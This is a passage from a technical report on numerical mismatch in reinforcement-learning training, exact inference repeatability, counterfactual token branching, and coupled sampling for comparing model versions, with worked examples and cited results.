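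The claim that the numerical difference stays constant probably holds only early in training. The runs behind it lasted 40 steps, while the collapses in the other studies mostly came after hundreds. In Ke and colleagues' BF16 runs, the KL divergence between the two programs rose during the collapse, even though they measured it with the same weights in both.

The evidence best supports mismatch between the generation and training programs as the cause of numerical collapse. Stale weights cannot explain the VeXact result, because each batch was used for only one update, and low precision alone cannot explain the compilation test, where two BF16 programs trained stably together. Kernels determine where the programs differ, precision affects by how much, and expert switching can make a small difference large. Stale weights are a separate problem that can be worse in systems where the generator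 falls far behind.

### Effects on the trained model

A collapse can change the model's reasoning as well as its score. In some of Li and colleagues' runs with stale weights, Qwen3-1.7B ended up writing answers of only about 26 tokens, and in another it wrote until it reached the length limit.

A run that does not collapse may still produce a model that performs worse in use. Importance weighting improves the model as the trainer computes it, but users get the model as the generator computes it. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. Their best BF16 run with importance weighting scored 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for FP16. This is weak evidence for the gap, because the BF16 run also learned more slowly and the test has only 30 problems.

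The mismatch can also distort research on training methods. Qi and colleagues found large differences between learning algorithms in BF16, where several collapsed, but the same algorithms performed almost equally well in FP16. A ranking of algorithms from BF16 runs may therefore partly reflect how well each tolerates numerical error, and a method that fails with one pair of training and inference programs could succeed with another.

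## What does exact repeatability let us verify about a change in reasoning?

Inference is exactly repeatable if the same weights, prompt, seed and configuration always give the same logits and the same text. This helps a developer who trains a reasoning model on a few hundred extra solutions and wants to know how that changed its reasoning. If the developer runs the model before and after training with the same prompt, seed and configuration, any difference in the output must come from the training. Repeatability doesn't show whether the difference matters. An AI system that rewrites its own prompt or decoding rule would face the same question about how its reasoning changed.

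### Tracing a difference to its cause

With exact repeatability, a developer who finds an odd step in last month's log can regenerate the answer and inspect anything the model computed, including values that nobody saved. Saving everything in advance would be impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the BF16 logits alone would take 2 GB for a 10,000-token answer. The developer instead only has to keep the weights, the prompt, the seed and a working copy of the configuration.

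Repeatability also makes comparing two runs a controlled experiment. If only the weights differ, they cause any difference in the output, and the developer doesn't have to rule out server load or an old cache. How closely the two runs can be compared depends on what the developer changed.

| Change | What the two runs still share |
|---|---|
| Decoding rule | All text before the divergence point, and every logit up to and including that step |
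| Weights | All text before the divergence point, but generally not the logits |
| Prompt | Possibly the opening words of the answer, but generally not the logits |

A new decoding rule is the easiest change to study because the developer can see the exact step where the old and new rules picked different tokens from the same logits.

A change to the prompt can have effects unrelated to its meaning. An extra space may add a token, which moves every later token by one place. Some tokens then fall into a different split of the attention sum, which changes the rounding. The edit caused that difference, but it isn't an effect the developer wants to learn about.

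### Branching a chain at one token

The developer can also stop a chain at a chosen token, replace that token and let the model continue. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of a question about the current British head of state. If the model writes that the current year is 2021, it answers Queen Elizabeth, but if it writes 2024, it answers King Charles. On a repeatable system, the original chain is an exact control because continuing it without an edit reproduces the original text, whereas on an ordinary server it might continue differently.

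With sampling, the continuation must also use the same random numbers as the original run at each position. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that sending the edited text back with the original seed is not enough. If the edit is at token 40, the original run used its 41st set of random numbers for the next token, but a fresh run would use its first. Their method saves the random number generator's state at every step, which takes little memory, and resumes from the state for the next token.

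They tested this on answers to 2,000 chat questions, using Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. In each answer, they replaced one token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. Continuations that reused the original random numbers stayed closer to the original text than continuations that used new random numbers. A developer who didn't reuse the random numbers would mistake some of the variation from new draws for an effect of the edit.

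Even with the same random numbers, a trivial edit can have a large effect. In one example, Llama 3 wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a Golden Isle, and the researchers renamed her Maeve. The next sentence stayed the same, but the plot changed after that. Lyra loses her crew and ends up alone, while Maeve is reunited with a lost love.

Branching can also reveal an effect that averages hide. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 invent 114 people, and the median incomes of the men and women were the same. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the description using the original random numbers. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men who were changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women who were changed to men. The researchers describe the effect as moderate.

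Exact branching requires both batch invariance and identical bits from prefill and decode, because a server normally processes the saved part of a chain in prefill. In the audit by Qin and colleagues, prefill and decode gave different bits in some deterministic modes.

What the model "would have written" after an edit also depends on the sampling method. Chatzi and colleagues explain that two samplers can draw from identical token probabilities and still choose different tokens after an edit. A single branch uses only one set of random numbers, so it can't show whether the edited token usually matters. Estimating that takes many continuations.

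### A harmless change also alters the text

A difference in text may mean very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model's last hidden state is the single number 16, and only two tokens are possible. Each token's logit is 16 times its weight.

| Version | Weight for "So" | Weight for "Thus" | Logit for "So" | Logit for "Thus" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2578125 | 1.25 | 20.125 | 20 | So |
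| After training | 1.25 | 1.2578125 | 20 | 20.125 | Thus |

Each weight has moved by 1/128, the smallest change BF16 can store at that size. The probability of "So" at temperature 1 has fallen only from 53% to 47%, but greedy decoding now picks "Thus" every time. A rounding difference of one BF16 step in each logit would have caused the same switch without any training.

Exact repeatability proves that the new weights caused this token to flip, but not that the model now reasons differently, even if the next 10,000 tokens are different. Useful and pointless weight changes both shift nearly every logit, and both will reverse some near-ties between tokens.

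For example, Du and colleagues' two stored copies of TinyLlama, one in BF16 and one in FP16, produced different texts on 12% of problems, although nobody had tried to change how the model behaved.

Only a pattern over many prompts and seeds would support the conclusion that training taught a model to experiment with small cases. A few pairs of transcripts could easily mislead a developer. The old version might solve one problem with algebra while the new one tries small cases, and the next problem might show the opposite.

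Two runs of an exactly repeatable system always match, so an ordinary A/A comparison can't show how much difference to expect from an arbitrary change to the model. A placebo change would be a better baseline. The developer could randomly perturb the weights of several copies of the old model, by about as much as training moved them, and measure how often the copies' answers change. If the trained version differs from the original no more than these copies do, the differences in text are no evidence that training changed the reasoning in any particular direction.

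Repeatability doesn't remove luck in the choice of questions either. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Even if both models always repeat their answers, the second is not reliably better, because a score near 50 would typically move by about five points on another 100 questions of the same kind.

### Giving both versions the same random numbers

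When a developer compares two versions of a model by sampling, one may do better by chance. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, reduce this problem by giving both versions the same random numbers. In their example, an evaluator unknowingly compares two copies of one model. The copies give different answers when each uses its own random numbers, so the evaluator may need many samples to establish that they are equally good. With shared random numbers and exactly repeatable logits, every answer matches.

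Their method uses the Gumbel-max rule. At each step, the software draws a separate random number g_i for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest value of

log p_i + g_i, where g_i = −log(−log u_i)

Here p_i is the token's probability and u_i is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This picks each token with probability p_i. Two versions are coupled if they use the same g_i at the same step.

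Suppose the original version gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the random numbers are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. The table shows which token two possible new versions would choose.

| Version | Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% and 40% | −0.31 | −0.42 | A |
| New, more in favour of A | 70% and 30% | −0.16 | −0.70 | A |
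| New, less in favour of A | 55% and 45% | −0.40 | −0.30 | B |

If the sampler chose token A, a change that makes A more likely relative to the alternatives can't make it choose a different token. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. They warn that common settings that exclude unlikely tokens before sampling can violate it.

Each random number is assigned to a token rather than to a position in a sorted list, so it doesn't matter if two tokens swap ranks. In Yuan and colleagues' "know" and "have" example, the token would change in only about 3% of draws, compared with about 90% for a sampler that sorts the tokens by probability.

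In the "So" and "Thus" example, the two versions would disagree about 50% of the time if they sampled with separate random numbers and 6% of the time if they shared them. The 6% equals the change in probability, so it reflects what training did at that step much more fairly than the 100% disagreement under greedy decoding.

### How much coupling saves

Coupling doesn't change how often either version succeeds. It changes only which of their answers the developer compares. For a given question, let A and B be the two versions' scores. Then

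Var(A − B), separate draws = Var(A − B), shared draws + 2 Cov(A, B), shared draws

If the versions tend to succeed on the same draws, the covariance is positive and the developer needs fewer samples. Coupling then cancels some of the random variation in answers that remains after pairing the results by question.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on college computer science questions from MMLU. Coupling needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the gap between the models' scores with the same accuracy. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, such as compressed copies of one model. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and coupling did not reduce the number of samples needed.

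These savings may be much smaller for long reasoning. The models answered the MMLU questions with a single letter, which is too short for the coupling to break down. The reported results on GSM8K and HumanEval are similar, but neither benchmark requires the very long chains that reasoning models write.

After the divergence point, both versions still use the same random numbers, but on different texts. If one version has an extra word, a random number that helps choose a verb in one text may help choose a noun in the other. The two chains then behave more and more like separate samples.

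As a simple model, suppose each version solves a problem half the time, pairs that never diverge always get the same result, and pairs that diverge get independent results. The saving then equals the share of pairs that never diverge. If that share is 40%, the developer needs 40% fewer samples, but if it is 2%, the saving is only 2%. The true saving could be larger because some diverged chains will still use the same method and reach the same answer.

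Wang calls fixing the seed a brittle way to reduce noise because it works only on the exact same model. The MMLU results show that this is too strong for short answers from similar models, but it is probably close to the truth for long chains of reasoning. Coupling takes no extra compute, so a developer may as well use it, as long as the analysis doesn't assume that it reduces noise. It requires the two versions to have the same vocabulary, which a retrained model normally keeps.

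### When coupling changes the winner

Coupling can also affect rankings based on which of two answers a judge prefers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, where each prompt has one good and one bad answer. A model wins a comparison if it gives the good answer and its opponent gives the bad one.

| Model | Good answers, prompt 1 | Good answers, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws |
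|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 gives the most good answers, but it ranks last with separate draws and first with shared draws. More samples would not remove this reversal. The researchers conclude that a model's apparent advantage in such rankings may come from the randomness of generation. But the reversal also depends on counting wins and ignoring losses. Ranking by wins minus losses gives the same order with separate or shared draws, so a developer can avoid the problem without sharing draws.

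The effect also appeared when GPT-4o judged answers to 500 chat questions, with ten seeds each. With separate draws, Llama 3.1 8B and a copy compressed to 8 bits had win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to tell apart. With shared draws, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. The judge also declared 24% more ties between the two models, probably because more of their answers were alike.

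### Does deterministic inference hide what a model can do?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) makes the most direct objection to deterministic inference. A language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and the paper argues that reducing these probabilities to one fixed answer hides both abilities and dangers.

They support this by comparing one greedy answer with many sampled ones in several tests. On reworded versions of standard language-understanding questions, GPT-4o kept 75% to 84% of its original accuracy with greedy decoding, depending on the task, and 87% to 93% with a majority vote over ten samples. On detecting sentiment and sarcasm, most of the open models scored 8 to 22 points higher with a vote over 16 samples than with greedy decoding.

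In a third test, models had to summarise news articles while following instructions about length, content and style. Mixtral-8×22B met all the requirements 49% of the time with greedy decoding and 68% when the researchers picked the best of eight samples. For the much smaller Phi-2, the figures were 30% and 35%.

The researchers also apply the argument to reasoning and safety. With greedy decoding, a model may fail on a problem that it would often solve with a different chain of reasoning. A model that gives one safe reply may also, in rare cases, give a dangerous reply to the same prompt.

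The sampled results in these comparisons also get more attempts, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of sampling. In the summary test, the researchers chose among the eight samples using the same scores that defined success. A model that succeeded on 10% of attempts at every task could succeed on 57% of tasks this way. The paper also seems unfinished in places. One chart is labeled "placeholder", and a caption gives a range of 0.89 to 0.96 for results that include 0.80 and 0.86.

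The general point is still sound, because one greedy answer is a poor summary of a model. Yuan and colleagues' DeepSeek-Qwen results on AIME'24, for example, were about nine points lower with greedy decoding than with sampling. This is a reason not to rely on a single answer, but it doesn't count against repeatable arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* treats greedy decoding as the purpose of batch-invariant kernels, but those kernels work at any temperature. Under Qin and colleagues' definition, two requests must match only if they start with the same sampler state. A different seed can therefore give a different answer, and each answer is repeatable.

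A developer can run seeds 1 to 300 on a deterministic system to see a wide range of the model's behaviour. If the model gives a dangerous reply 1% of the time, the 300 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. The developer can then regenerate that exact reply, branch it, and run the retrained version with the same seed. Rounding noise is a poor substitute for seeded sampling because its effects depend on server load and nobody can control its level.

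The researchers accept deterministic modes for debugging, regression testing and some reinforcement learning, but they object to making determinism the normal standard for evaluating and deploying models. The objection has some merit as a warning about habits, since an organisation that always sees the same answer may forget that the model could have given others. Fixing one seed for every test would have the same drawback as greedy decoding.

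### What a perfect replay cannot show

A deterministic system can produce the same errors on every run. For example, a faulty kernel could damage every answer. If the developer tests both versions on that system, the fault affects both, and the comparison may not reveal it. Once someone suspects the fault, repeatability makes it easier to study.

Exact repeatability also lets us attribute a change to the new weights only on the configuration tested. Suppose that on an H100 the old model solves problem 17 and the retrained model fails it. The new weights caused that failure, but on an A100 the old model might fail and the new one succeed, just as repeatably. A claim about a single problem should therefore hold across several configurations, or at least several seeds, before the developer treats it as a fact about the model.

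Replaying a chain also doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer. A model might arrive at an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. A replay would reproduce the same steps and answer in either case.

Branching gives better evidence. If the chain contains the step "15% of 80 is 12", the developer can change the 12 to 14 and see whether the final answer changes. If it does, the written number influenced the answer. If it doesn't, the model may have either not used the number or corrected the mistake. The edit should be something the model could plausibly have written. Bigelow and colleagues tested only fairly likely alternatives because inserting a word like "coconut" would change the course of almost any text.

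Even a clear effect doesn't make the written steps a full explanation. Some of the forking tokens that Bigelow and colleagues found were punctuation marks or spaces, which someone reading the steps for an explanation would ignore.
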